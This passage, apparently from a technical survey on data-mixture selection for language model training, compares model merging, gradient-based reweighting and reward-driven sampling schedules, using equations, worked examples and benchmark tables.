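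Merging also misses interactions between sources during training. If a model can learn from one source only after it has learned something from another, an expert trained on the first source alone will not show that source's benefit. Including some shared data in every expert's training partly addresses this. In the pretraining experiments of *Decouple Searching from Training*, making half of each expert's data general text raised the rank correlation between merged and trained models from 0.65 to 0.79.

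### Linear merging in multimodal SFT

Berasi and colleagues tested merging in SFT of multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They sorted 23 datasets into four sources: general questions about images, reading text in images, visual perception and counting, and charts. They trained an expert on about 100,000 examples from each source. For comparison, they trained models on 7 mixtures of two sources, 21 of three and 20 of four, with the same number of examples per run. Most runs used LoRA, which needs fewer resources because it freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks. The rank correlation compares the merged models' averages with those of the models trained on the mixtures.

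| Model | Sources | Rank correlation | Equal weights | Chosen by merging | Best trained mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 2 | 0.71 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 3 | 0.68 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 4 | 0.77 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Intern3.5-VL, 2 billion | 2 | 0.57 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Intern3.5-VL, 2 billion | 3 | 0.78 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
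| Intern3.5-VL, 2 billion | 4 | 0.74 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 4 | not given | 72.9 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Intern3.5-VL, 8 billion | 4 | not given | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.0 |

Over these eight cases, the mixtures chosen by merging beat equal weights by an average of 0.16 points, about half of the 0.33 points available. The choice of mixture hardly affects such a broad average, so this is a weak test of the method.

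The choice of mixture matters more when the goal is a single benchmark. With four sources, the chosen mixture came within one point of the best on 8 of the 14 benchmarks for the smaller Qwen model and on 10 for the smaller Intern model. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the Intern model scored 32.2 with the chosen mixture and 25.2 with equal weights. Some choices were clearly poor. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, the Qwen model scored 58.5 with the chosen mixture, 62.0 with equal weights and 63.0 with the best mixture.

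Some of the best mixtures for general benchmarks were surprising. Both models did best on OK-VQA with large shares of text-reading and visual perception data, and the merged models' scores also favored such mixtures. On VQAv2, the best mixture emphasized text reading and charts for Qwen but not for Intern. Berasi and colleagues conclude that weights found for one base model may not suit another.

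The experts also need enough training. When Berasi and colleagues used experts trained on 50,000 examples to rank the 100,000-example runs, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.72, almost as high as with full-length experts. With 10,000 examples, they fell to 0.40 and 0.28. This is consistent with the first-order argument for short training, because that argument compares runs of equal length, and a short expert gives little information about how a source will affect a long run.

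When Berasi and colleagues trained all the language model's parameters instead of using LoRA, the chosen mixtures still beat equal weights by about 0.7 points but scored about one point below the best, a larger gap than with LoRA. They suspect that their learning rate, which they had not adjusted for full fine-tuning, moved the experts too far apart.

### Mid-training and pretraining

Mid-training continues training on selected, high-quality text after pretraining and before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues applied merging at this stage to an 8-billion-parameter model with four data sources: math, code, instruction data and web text. They trained each expert on 5 billion tokens, evaluated 40 merged models, and fitted a LightGBM surrogate to the scores to search for mixtures between those tested.

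After training on 200 billion tokens with the recommended mixture, the model averaged 58.4, compared with 57.9 for a mixture that specialists had tuned by hand over ten full runs and 54.2 for sampling in proportion to size. A mixture chosen by a RegMix-style surrogate fitted to those ten runs reached 58.1. The mixture found with the 8-billion-parameter model also beat the hand-tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model.

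To test the ranking, Wang and colleagues did full training runs on 12 mixtures. The rank correlation between the results and the merging predictions was 0.92 for the overall score and ranged from 0.72 for language understanding to 0.98 for knowledge. With only 12 mixtures, a 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation is roughly 0.7 to 0.98.

The pretraining version, in *Decouple Searching from Training*, had a larger test set: 96 mixtures of seven sources, each used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Merging seven experts, each trained on 30 billion tokens, gave a rank correlation of 0.81, averaged over general, code and math benchmarks. Proxy runs took about 1,344 billion tokens in total, more than six times as many, to reach 0.82. The merged models were much less reliable for ranking mixtures within the best quarter, where the correlation was 0.59, and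 zero for general benchmarks.

### OP-Mix and continual instruction tuning

Fine-tuning data often arrive in stages, and training only on the newest dataset can make a model forget earlier skills. OP-Mix, a method from Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, chooses how much old data to mix in. At each stage, it trains one LoRA adapter on the old mixture and one on each new source, all starting from the current model. For a single new source, it then

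- merges the two adapters at nine ratios, from 10% to 90% new data,
- measures the loss of each merged model and fits a log-linear curve for each evaluation set,
- picks the ratio with the lowest average predicted loss, plus a small penalty for moving away from equal weights,
- trains the full model on that mixture.

OP-Mix keeps the relative proportions of the old sources fixed, so it needs only two short adapter runs per new source, however many sources came before. For the same reason, it cannot detect when one old source should shrink relative to another.

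Hu and colleagues applied OP-Mix to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned tool use, science and medicine in turn. OP-Mix with ordinary SFT reached an average final accuracy of 60.0%. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own generated answers, reached 60.2%, and OP-Mix used 95% less computation. That saving is little evidence of how much computation it takes to find a mixture, because self-distillation uses most of its computation to generate answers. Combining the two methods gave 61.9%.

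Continual mid-training of models with 150 to 530 million parameters provides a closer test of the mixture estimates. OP-Mix's loss averaged 0.9% above that of the best mixture in a sweep, compared with 2.9% for a fixed rule of 10% old data. A fixed rule of 30% old data did nearly as well as OP-Mix in the one stage where Hu and colleagues tried it on their smallest model, narrowing the gap from 1.1% to 0.3%. In six direct comparisons, the estimated best share of new data was typically off by 3.1 percentage points.

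### Fewer runs, but not always less computation

Merging needs K training runs for K sources, or 19 for the Tülu 3 datasets. The loss formula of Li and colleagues would need 4K + 1 runs, or 77. RegMix-style surrogates have no fixed number, but Liu and colleagues used 512 runs for 17 sources. Berasi and colleagues compared merging with regression on trained mixtures. For Qwen, regression needed 15 or 16 runs to match merging with three or four. For Intern with three sources, regression never matched merging, though they caution that they had only 24 runs available.

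The length of each run matters as much as the number. This table compares the experts' total training with one run of the kind they were meant to predict, leaving out the cost of evaluation:

| Study | Stage | Sources | Length of each expert | Total expert training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berasi and colleagues | Multimodal SFT | 4 | 100% | 4 runs | 0.74–0.77 |
| Berasi and colleagues | Multimodal SFT | 4 | 50% | 2 runs | 0.72–0.75 |
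| Berasi and colleagues | Multimodal SFT | 4 | 10% | 0.4 runs | 0.28–0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mid-training | 4 | 2.5% | 0.1 runs | 0.92 |
| *Decouple Searching from Training* | Pretraining | 7 | 60% | 4.2 runs | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues report a 100-fold saving over manual tuning, but such short experts may work only when they still train on billions of tokens. In SFT, merging can take as much computation as the alternatives. For three sources and a final run of 20 million tokens, three half-length experts would use 30 million tokens, about as many as Li and colleagues' 13 short runs. For a final run of 200 million tokens, the experts would use 300 million, while the short runs would use the same number as before, although predictions based on them become less accurate. Training five full-length experts of Tang and colleagues' large model would take slightly more computation than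 their 512 small runs.

Evaluation adds to the compute needed in SFT, where training runs are short. The multimodal study tested each merged model on about 54,000 benchmark questions, while a training run used about 100,000 examples. Answering a question usually takes less compute than training on an example, but testing hundreds of candidates would still take a lot.

The advantage also shrinks as the number of sources grows. When *Decouple Searching from Training* divided the same kind of data into 15 sources instead of seven, merging used 151 billion tokens to reach a correlation of 0.80, while ordinary proxy runs used 448 billion to reach 0.81. That is about a threefold saving, down from sixfold with seven sources.

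### What a high rank correlation leaves open

A high rank correlation means that a mixture with a high merged score will probably do well in real training. That is enough to choose a mixture but not to estimate the size of any source's effect, because rank correlation ignores the distances between scores.

Suppose mixture B takes mixture A and moves a tenth of the data from chat to code, and mixture C takes B and moves another tenth from chat to math. For A, B and C, the trained models score 50, 58 and 60, and the merged models score 50, 52 and 60. The rank correlation is 1, but the move to code adds eight points in the trained models and only two in the merged ones, while the move to math adds two points in the trained models and eight in the merged ones.

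Merged models distort scores unevenly. In the pretraining study, merging experts trained on 50 billion tokens preserved the trained models' full scores on general benchmarks, but only 82% on code and 73% on math. Wang and colleagues found a more regular pattern in a separate mid-training test with nine mixtures of math and code, where the merged and trained scores followed similar curves with a fairly constant offset. A constant offset would preserve the differences between mixtures, so merged models might show how much a change in mixture affects scores in such cases, but this test covers only one pair of sources.

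The chosen weights are also a poor measure of each source's effect. When Hu and colleagues halved or doubled the learning rate of their adapters, the selected share of new data moved by about five percentage points, while the loss after full training changed by at most 0.001. *Decouple Searching from Training* warns that the effect of very small sources on the final model is difficult to estimate reliably, so their optimized weights may be even less informative.

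## Weighting sources by how their gradients affect a validation loss

Merging still requires training an expert on each source, whereas gradient methods can learn the weights in a single run. They estimate how giving each source slightly more weight would change the validation loss, then shift weight toward the sources that would lower it.

### The derivative for a fully trained model

As before, θ(w) minimizes the weighted training loss Σ_i w_i L_i(θ). For the moment, the weights can be any positive numbers and need not sum to one. At the minimum, the source gradients cancel:

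Σ_i w_i g_i = 0.

Now raise w_j by a tiny amount ε. This adds ε·g_j to the sum, so the parameters must move by some amount d to bring it back to zero. Moving by d changes the sum by H·d, where H = Σ_i w_i H_i is the Hessian of the weighted loss. Setting ε·g_j + H·d = 0 gives d = −ε·H^(−1) g_j. If g_val is the gradient of the validation loss, that loss changes by g_val·d, so

∂L_val/∂w_j = −g_val^T H^(−1) g_j.

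A negative value means that more weight on source j would lower the validation loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data opposes changes to the parameters. In a direction of high curvature, even a small move creates a large opposing gradient, so extra weight on a source hardly changes the final model, while the same weight moves the parameters much further in a flat direction.

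The derivatives, each multiplied by its source's weight, add up to zero because the weighted source gradients cancel. So unless all the derivatives are zero, raising some weights lowers the validation loss and raising others increases it. At the best mixture, the derivative is zero for every source in use.

*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) derives the same formula for weights on individual examples. It assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, so the loss has exactly one minimum and H has an inverse. Language models' training losses are not strongly convex, and fine-tuning usually stops before any minimum. The Hessian of an 8-billion-parameter model would also have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method has to approximate the formula.

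### Looking one step ahead

The simplest approximation replaces the full training run with one gradient step. If the step has learning rate ρ, then

L_val(θ − ρ Σ_i w_i g_i) ≈ L_val(θ) − ρ Σ_i w_i (g_i · g_val).

The derivative with respect to w_i is now −ρ times the inner product g_i · g_val. This inner product, the gradient alignment score, is positive when a step on the source also lowers the validation loss. The number ρ replaces the inverse Hessian of the exact formula.

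This can change which source looks best. Suppose a model has two parameters and the validation gradient is (1, 1). Source A has the gradient (2, 0) and source B has (0, 1). Their inner products with the validation gradient are 2 and 1, so A looks better. But if the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, the exact formula gives A a benefit of 2/10 = 0.2 and B a benefit of 1/0.5 = 2. Extra weight on B is therefore ten times as beneficial over a full run, even though a single step on A makes more immediate progress.

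A common way to use the scores is the exponentiated update, which multiplies each weight by exp(η·a_i), where a_i is the inner product for source i and η is a step size, and then divides the results by their sum. Suppose three sources start with equal weights, the inner products are 2, 0.6 and −1, and η is 0.5. The factors are e^1 ≈ 2.718, e^0.3 ≈ 1.350 and e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607. Because the starting weights are equal, dividing these factors by their sum gives the new weights, which are about 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13.

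The second source loses weight even though training on it lowers the validation loss, because training on the first source lowers it more. Adding the same number to all three inner products would not change the weights, so the weights cannot show whether the sources are all helpful or all harmful. If the inner products stayed the same, a second update would give weights of 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04, and after ten updates the first source would have 99.9% of the weight.

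Gradient similarity can also serve as a reward for a learned sampler, as in MultiDDS, a method for multilingual translation.

### Dynamic Gradient Alignment in pretraining

*Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (Fan, Grangier and Ablin, 2024) applies this update during pretraining. The method takes a large corpus divided into sources and a small set of examples from the target task, too few to train on directly. At regular intervals, it computes one gradient per source and one on the target examples, updates the weights, and blends the new weights into a moving average. The model then trains on data sampled with the averaged weights. The paper's pseudocode has a minus sign in the exponent, which would favor harmful sources, but the formula in its text is correct. Unlike its predecessor DoGE, Dynamic Gradient Alignment needs no proxy run, because it adjusts the weights during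 the real run.

With k sources and an update every T steps, the average step takes 1 + (k + 1)/T times as much computation as an ordinary one. Fan and colleagues call this overhead minimal, which is true when T is much larger than k. In their main experiments, with 64 sources and an update every 100 steps, the overhead is 65% by this formula. For corpora split into thousands of clusters, they learn 23 weights rather than one per cluster. Each weight applies to a fixed mix of clusters that resembles one reference dataset.

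The first experiments used 125-million-parameter models trained on web text. When each source had only 30 million tokens, models trained on a fixed mixture chosen by text similarity overfitted. Dynamic Gradient Alignment can avoid this because the gradient on a source shrinks as the model learns that source, which lowers the source's score. But without the moving average, the weight jumped from one source to the next and the loss spiked. The moving average stabilized training and did no harm when data were plentiful.

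Fan and colleagues then trained 750-million-parameter models with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as the target. Models trained with their method predicted the text of held-out questions better than models trained with similarity weighting, but didn't answer more of them correctly. With half the questions as target data, accuracy was 26.8% to 28.0%, compared with 27.7% to 28.4% for similarity weighting and 26.1% for the corpus's natural proportions. Guessing gives 25%, so results from models this small can hardly show whether the better mixture taught them anything useful for the test.

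### One-step weights in fine-tuning

In SFT, Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2025), in *ADAPT*, use a one-step derivative to divide a fixed token budget among tasks. Each iteration takes a trial step on the weighted training loss and measures the validation loss v_i on every task. It then adjusts the weights to lower

τ log Σ_i exp(v_i/τ),

which is a smooth version of the largest task loss. They set τ to 0.3, so a task whose loss is 0.6 higher than another's counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much in the validation gradient. This favors neglected tasks, but it also favors tasks whose answers are simply hard to predict. A comparison with a reference model, as in DoReMi, would partly correct for that. A second term in the objective favors even weights.

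Kadasi and colleagues trained three models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters on 20 task types from Natural Instructions, a collection of tasks with written instructions. The budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of the available tokens, and each run used one H100 processor. ADAPT had the best average score across 11 benchmarks in four of the nine combinations of model and budget, and a uniform or size-proportional mixture had the best in the other five. Most of the differences were 0.3 points or less. But ADAPT needed only 4% to 38% of the tokens to reach the fixed mixtures' best validation loss.

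The learned mixture is probably not the main reason for that speed. For the Gemma model at the 1% budget, Kadasi and colleagues report an effective number of tasks, 1/Σ_i w_i², of 19.7 out of a possible 20, so a typical weight was only about 0.6 percentage points away from the uniform 5%. A uniform run uses almost the same mixture, yet ADAPT needed far fewer tokens. The listed settings suggest that ADAPT updated the model after about 24 examples and the baselines after 64, so ADAPT took more steps per token. The token budget also excludes the validation batches that ADAPT processes.

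*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single proxy model to find fixed weights for a larger model. The proxy draws equally from all sources and multiplies each source's loss by its weight. Every few training steps, the program updates the weights with the one-step derivative. The objective is the validation loss plus a tenth of the training loss and a small term that favors even weights. The developer then trains the larger model with the weights from the last update.

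For SFT, the proxy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the target was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math model. Tan and colleagues mixed eight sources, including math, code, dialogue and science, and used two math benchmarks as the objective. The table compares FastMix with RegMix and CLIMB, which trains proxies in rounds and narrows the search to promising mixtures. The scores are averages over four benchmarks for SFT and 14 for pretraining.

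| Stage | Method | Proxy models | Search time (GPU-hours) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | FastMix | 1 | 2.2 | 65.4 |
| SFT | CLIMB | 64 | 117.4 | 59.9 |
| SFT | RegMix | 64 | 115.9 | below 59.9 |
| Pretraining | FastMix | 1 | 1.3 | 48.2 |
| Pretraining | CLIMB | 64 | 71.9 | 47.5 |
| Pretraining | RegMix | 512 | 720.5 | 47.2 |

RegMix spent about 1.8 hours on each of its SFT proxies, and FastMix's whole search took only slightly longer than that. The roughly 50-fold reduction in hours comes almost entirely from training one proxy instead of 64. FastMix's 5.5-point lead is large, and it did best on all four SFT benchmarks, including programming and science, although its search used only math. But AIME 2024 has just 30 questions, so a single answer on it changes the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points.

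Tan and colleagues report several limitations of FastMix. On their industrial data, both FastMix and RegMix produced very noisy weights when the proxy model had fewer than 0.5 billion parameters. Benchmark accuracy has no usable gradient, and attempts to estimate one rarely converged, so they recommend using the SFT loss on benchmark-style questions instead. They also observed that some sources matter early in training and others only much later. Weights taken from the final update therefore reflect what mattered at the end of the proxy's run, but the target model uses them from the start.

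FastMix also relies on loss weights and sampling proportions being interchangeable, which is exactly true only for the expected gradient. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) tested the difference in pretraining by keeping the data stream fixed and changing only the loss weights. The stream mixed two kinds of data in a ratio of 7 to 1 or 3 to 1, and doubling the loss weight on the scarcer, more reasoning-heavy kind improved scores on both MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Changing the loss weights also gave better trade-offs between the two benchmarks than most changes to the sampling ratio did. A weight that works as a loss multiplier may therefore not be the best sampling proportion.

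### Keeping the end of training in view

Ming, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *IDEAL*, return to the exact formula. They first fine-tune a model on the whole SFT collection, then estimate the derivative with an approximate inverse Hessian. Each source has a factor β_i, which starts at zero. If source i has N_i examples, its new mixture weight is

(1 + β_i)N_i / Σ_j (1 + β_j)N_j.

IDEAL repeats some examples when β_i is positive and drops some when it is negative. It adjusts these factors to lower the loss on separate reference data, trains the model again, and repeats the procedure. On reasoning, math, code and instruction following, IDEAL scored about 7% higher on average than a uniform mixture. After two rounds, it also beat models trained for a single skill.

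IDEAL requires a complete training run each round, so it saves less computation than FastMix in order to account for effects over a longer stretch of training. The derivative also describes only small changes around the current mixture, so a large adjustment can overshoot. Ming and colleagues justify repeating data with an earlier finding that up to four repetitions are nearly as good as new data. That finding came from pretraining and may not hold in SFT, since IFEval scores dropped when Li and colleagues repeated instruction data.

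Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, avoid the Hessian with a penalty method. It trains two copies of the model. Copy u minimizes the weighted training loss L_train, and copy v minimizes L_val + α·L_train, where α is a large number. The derivative for source i is then

α·(L_i(v) − L_i(u)).

If the copy that also trains on validation data has the lower loss on a source, that source should get more weight. This comparison accounts for the inverse Hessian. When α is large, v differs from u by about −(1/α)·H^(−1) g_val, so the loss on source i differs by about −(1/α)·g_i^T H^(−1) g_val. Multiplying by α gives the exact derivative. In practice, both copies train while the weights change, so neither reaches its minimum and the result is approximate.

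Pan and colleagues tested this with 18 sources and about 4.2 million examples. They included nine of the sources, all translations of the instruction dataset Alpaca, as irrelevant data. The validation examples imitated MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn conversations that a language model grades from 0 to 10. The researchers trained the final models on 10,000 examples drawn with the learned weights. RHO-LOSS, the strongest baseline, selects examples on which the model still does worse than a reference model.

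| Model | Largest learned weights | Uniform | RHO-LOSS | ScaleBiO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | WildChat 0.711, Airoboros 0.154, ChatAlpaca 0.119 | 6.11 | 6.89 | 7.12 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | SlimOrca 0.945, LMSYS-Chat 0.008, ShareGPT4 0.004 | 6.66 | 7.34 | 7.76 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Alpaca in Portuguese 0.198, Korean 0.180, Italian 0.080 | 5.31 | 7.38 | 7.51 |

ScaleBiO has the better scores, but its weights are hard to explain. Half the examples under uniform weighting are translations, so a method could beat it just by dropping them. But Gemma's three largest weights are all on those translations, and its score still rose by more than two points. Qwen's mixture is almost entirely SlimOrca, and Pan and colleagues don't report how well SlimOrca would do alone. Like Li and colleagues, they suspect that differences in pretraining explain the weights.

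The math experiments have the opposite problem, in that the gain seems too large for the change in weights. With ten sources, ScaleBiO raised the Qwen2 model's GSM8K score from 65.0 with uniform weights to 74.1. Its three largest weights were only 0.132, 0.125 and 0.102, compared with a uniform weight of 0.1, so no source can have had less than 0.029. Something else in the training or the sampling may have contributed to the gain. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters gained about as much, rising from 78.1 to 87.1.

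The experiments took about 6,000 H100 GPU-hours in total. In the MT-Bench search, each copy of the model made three passes over 54,000 examples, processing 16 times as many as in the final run. That is a lot of computation to choose 10,000 examples, although a later model might be able to reuse the source weights. Source weights from the 8-billion-parameter Llama raised a 70-billion-parameter version's MT-Bench score from 7.85 to 8.05.

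*DomainPilot* (2026) argues that changing the proportions in every batch disrupts data loading and can leave processors idle long enough to cancel the gains. It names ScaleBiO as an example, but ScaleBiO's final run uses fixed weights, so the disruption would slow only the search for those weights. Dynamic Gradient Alignment changes its sampling during the actual training run, but only every 100 steps in its main experiments.

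### Why the weights can collapse

Updating the weights and the model together saves computation but can produce a poor mixture. Ivanova and Ablin showed this on a regression problem with two clusters of training points, only one of which matched the test data. The exact method spread the weight nearly evenly across the points in the useful cluster. Updating the model and the weights together put almost all the weight on a few points, and the model fitted the test data worse.

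Their analysis first keeps the model fixed and changes only the weights. The weights can settle only when every example with nonzero weight has the same derivative. For a model with p parameters, this is generally possible for at most p examples. That limit doesn't matter for a language model with billions of parameters and 20 sources, but another of their results is more relevant. If all examples have the same Hessian, the derivatives do not depend on the weights, and the example with the best derivative gets all the weight. One-step scores also do not depend on the weights while the model is fixed, which is why the first source in the earlier example ended up with 99.9% of the weight.

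In a real run, the model also changes. As it learns from the favored source, that source's score falls and others can catch up, so the outcome depends on how fast the weights change compared with the model. Ivanova and Ablin measured this on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of them mislabeled. When the learning rate for the weights was between 0.1 and 100 times the model's, the method found the correctly labeled images and was almost as accurate as a model trained only on them. At higher ratios, the weights collapsed and accuracy fell. Low ratios avoided this collapse but were slow, and training at 0.1 took about 1,000 times as long as at 100.

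Slow weight updates recover the exact solution only if the derivative includes the inverse Hessian. A one-step method ranks the sources by a different score, so it can converge to a different mixture even when its weights change slowly.

Later methods mostly add something that holds the weights back. The moving average in Dynamic Gradient Alignment clearly helped when data were scarce. ADAPT and FastMix add an entropy term, which favors even weights. Its effect is easy to calculate for one-step scores. If the model stands still, minimizing −ρ Σ_i w_i a_i + λ Σ_i w_i log w_i over the simplex gives

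w_i = exp(ρ·a_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(ρ·a_j/λ).

For inner products of 2, 0.6 and −1, the final weights are 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13 if λ = 2ρ, and 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04 if λ = ρ. The entropy term prevents the weights from collapsing onto one source, but how uneven they are depends on λ, which the developer picks.

The evidence for entropy terms is mixed. Removing the entropy term from ADAPT raised the validation loss, although the effective number of tasks fell only from 19.7 to 18.35. Kadasi and colleagues describe several tasks as dropping close to zero without it, but an effective number above 18 allows at most one task at zero, so there was little collapse to prevent in that run. Tan and colleagues found that such terms did not work particularly well on industrial data. They instead recommend a cap on repetition similar to UniMax's, for example at three times a source's original size, but the developer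 again has to choose the cap.

*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) learns a probability distribution over pretraining mixtures instead of a single list of weights. A small network takes the current loss on each source and outputs the distribution, from which the program samples a new mixture at every step. A penalty keeps the distribution from moving too far from uniform over the simplex, and its average becomes the final mixture. The learned weights were much steadier than DoReMi's, and the method matched RegMix's general accuracy with 0.8% of the compute. When the mixture was optimized for a specific target, the method scored 5.2 points higher than RegMix with 1.2% of the compute.

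To update the network, Yuan and colleagues move the model slightly forward and backward along the validation gradient and compare the training loss at the two points. For a single source, the difference in loss is proportional to the inner product of that source's gradient and the validation gradient. Their method therefore makes one-step scores less noisy, but the scores still measure the effect of only one training step.

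### Gradient size and the choice of validation data

An inner product depends on the size of the source gradient as well as its direction. Suppose the validation gradient has length 1. Source A has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the validation gradient, while source B has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. The inner product is 1 for A and 0.8 for B. A plain gradient step on A lowers the validation loss slightly more than a step on B, but it moves the model ten times as far, mostly in directions unrelated to the objective. Adam rescales its steps, so with Adam the longer gradient may not produce this extra reduction in loss.

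In SFT data selection, Dai, Zhang and colleagues found in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* that some tasks inherently have larger influence scores than others, so selection favors those tasks. Using the cosine similarity between gradients removes the part of this bias that comes from gradient length, but it also removes useful information. Dynamic Gradient Alignment treats a source's shrinking gradient as a sign that the model has already learned it.

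Data format can also distort the scores. Tan and colleagues report that FastMix failed when the training sequences were long pretraining texts and the validation examples were short SFT answers, because the two kinds of gradients differed drastically. Joining several short examples into one long sequence largely solved the problem. The low scores came from a length mismatch, so they were weak evidence of whether the sources were useful.

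Even accurate scores measure progress only on the chosen validation loss, and a lower loss did not clearly improve benchmark results for either Dynamic Gradient Alignment or ADAPT. Pan and colleagues warn that optimizing a single loss may also make a model less safe. If the validation set contains only math, the gradients of examples that decline harmful requests may well have an inner product near zero with the validation gradient, in which case the update will shift weight from those examples to math data.

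## Sampling schedules learned from rewards during training

Some sources matter mainly early or late in training, so reward methods learn a sampling schedule, a set of mixture weights that changes during the run. At intervals, the program uses the current model to compute a reward for each source, then samples more often from sources with high rewards. The run that learns the schedule also produces the final model.

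The loop has three steps:

1. Pick a source at random according to the current weights, and train on a batch from it.
2. Every S steps, take a fresh batch from every source and compute each source's reward.
3. Adjust the weights in favor of the sources with high rewards, and continue training.

### The Mixture-of-Skills update

Mixture-of-Skills applies this loop to SFT. A small neural network, the scorer, outputs the weights p_1, …, p_K, which start out equal. Every 100 steps, the program changes the scorer's parameters ψ by the rule

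ψ ← ψ + γ Σ_i R(i) ∇_ψ log p_ψ(i),

where R(i) is the reward of source i and γ is a learning rate. Each gradient points in the direction that raises the probability of one source, so a source with a higher reward pulls harder. The rule is a form of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method for rewards that have no usable derivative.

Ordinary REINFORCE samples one option at a time and rewards only that option. If the rewards stay fixed, it ends up putting all the probability on the best one. Mixture-of-Skills scores every source at each update, which changes the outcome. With fixed positive rewards, its rule climbs toward the maximum of Σ_i R(i) log p_i, which lies at

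p_i = R(i) / Σ_j R(j).

Rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give weights of 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20. The weights therefore do not collapse onto one source as they can under the exponentiated update, and equal rewards give equal weights whatever the prior mixture was. The weights may still be far from this limit when training ends, because a run on the four datasets has only about 4,800 steps and 48 scorer updates.

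Wu and colleagues designed two rewards. The first measures how similar a source is to the others. For a batch from each source, the program averages the model's last-layer hidden states, the vectors that represent each token. A source's reward is the average cosine between its averaged vector and those of all the sources. They reasoned that training on a source that resembles the others should help with them too.

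The second reward is relative perplexity, the current model's perplexity on a source divided by the original model's. A high ratio means the model has made little progress on that source. Wu and colleagues use a ratio because language models have lower perplexity on math text than on ordinary prose, even though math is difficult for them. However, the ratio tends to keep rewards high for sources with a low starting perplexity, such as math, because perplexity cannot fall below 1. A source that starts at 2 can never have a ratio under 0.5, while one that starts at 8 can reach 0.125.

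Either reward can also be smoothed by adding 90% of the new value to 10% of the previous one. The table shows the average of MMLU and MT-Bench, with MT-Bench rescaled to 100 points. The four sources were math, medicine, general chat and short language-processing tasks (NLP).

| Model | Best fixed rule | Similarity | Similarity, smoothed | Relative perplexity | Relative perplexity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
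| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion | 34.17 | 34.30 | 35.13 | 34.24 | 34.83 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 43.95 | 43.84 | 44.49 | 44.93 | 45.10 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61.40 | 62.49 | 63.85 | 63.00 | 63.26 |

The best version beat the best fixed rule by 0.96, 1.15 and 2.45 points, but training took about 20% longer. Smoothing improved results by as much as 1.36 points, a surprisingly large gain for a formula that keeps 90% of the new reward. Some of these differences may be noise.

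#### Two rewards, two sets of weights

On the Llama model, both rewards raised the weight of general chat and lowered the weight of medicine. The similarity reward left the weights of math and NLP roughly where they started, whereas relative perplexity raised math and lowered NLP. The smoothed versions still performed almost equally well, scoring 63.85 and 63.26. Treating the weights as a measure of each dataset's value would lead to different conclusions about math depending on which reward was used.

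The average hides some differences. The model trained with relative perplexity answered 32.8% of MMLU's math questions correctly, compared with 27.6% for the other model, but scored slightly lower on GSM8K (49.6 compared with 50.4). It was trained on a larger share of math data but did better on only one of these two math tests, and its smaller share of NLP data could also have contributed to the differences.

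Wu and colleagues also adapted the rewards to a single goal. In one version, they doubled the reward for math, which would raise its weight from 25% toward 40% if the rewards were otherwise equal. The average over three math tests rose from 30.88 to 31.91. Training on the math data alone gave only 27.04, so the other sources evidently helped with math.

### Gradient similarity and uncertainty in machine translation

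Mixture-of-Skills builds on two methods for training translation models from scratch. *Balancing Training for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tsvetkov and Neubig, 2020) introduced MultiDDS, which treats each language as a source. Its reward is the cosine between the gradient on a source and the gradient on validation data, so unlike the gradient alignment score, it doesn't depend on gradient length. A more stable version, MultiDDS-S, computes the cosine with each language's validation gradient separately and averages the results.

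In four tests with eight languages each, MultiDDS-S beat the best fixed rule by 0.30 to 0.71 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Repeating two of these tests with four random seeds gave a standard deviation of about 0.14, so even the smaller gains are probably real. Training took about 20 hours instead of 19.

The learned weights are harder to interpret. In one group of languages, MultiDDS reduced Korean's share the most, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how much Korean differs from the other languages. But Korean started with the largest share because it had the most data. The update rule moves the weights toward equality whenever the rewards are similar, which would shrink Korean's share even if its data were as useful as the rest.

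In *Uncertainty-Aware Balancing for Multilingual and Multi-Domain Neural Machine Translation Training*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) found a case where the similarity reward clearly failed. They trained English–German models on four kinds of text. Tanzil, a collection of Quran translations, supplied 9% of the sentence pairs, but MultiDDS-S raised its weight above 40%. A model trained only on Tanzil scored 40.66 BLEU on Tanzil's own test set and at most 0.22 on the other three, so the extra Tanzil data can hardly have helped with them. The similarity between Tanzil's training and validation gradients was at least about twice that of any other pair of training and validation gradients, and the averaged reward includes each source's similarity to itself. The similarity reward in Mixture-of-Skills avoids this problem because every source's cosine with itself is exactly 1.

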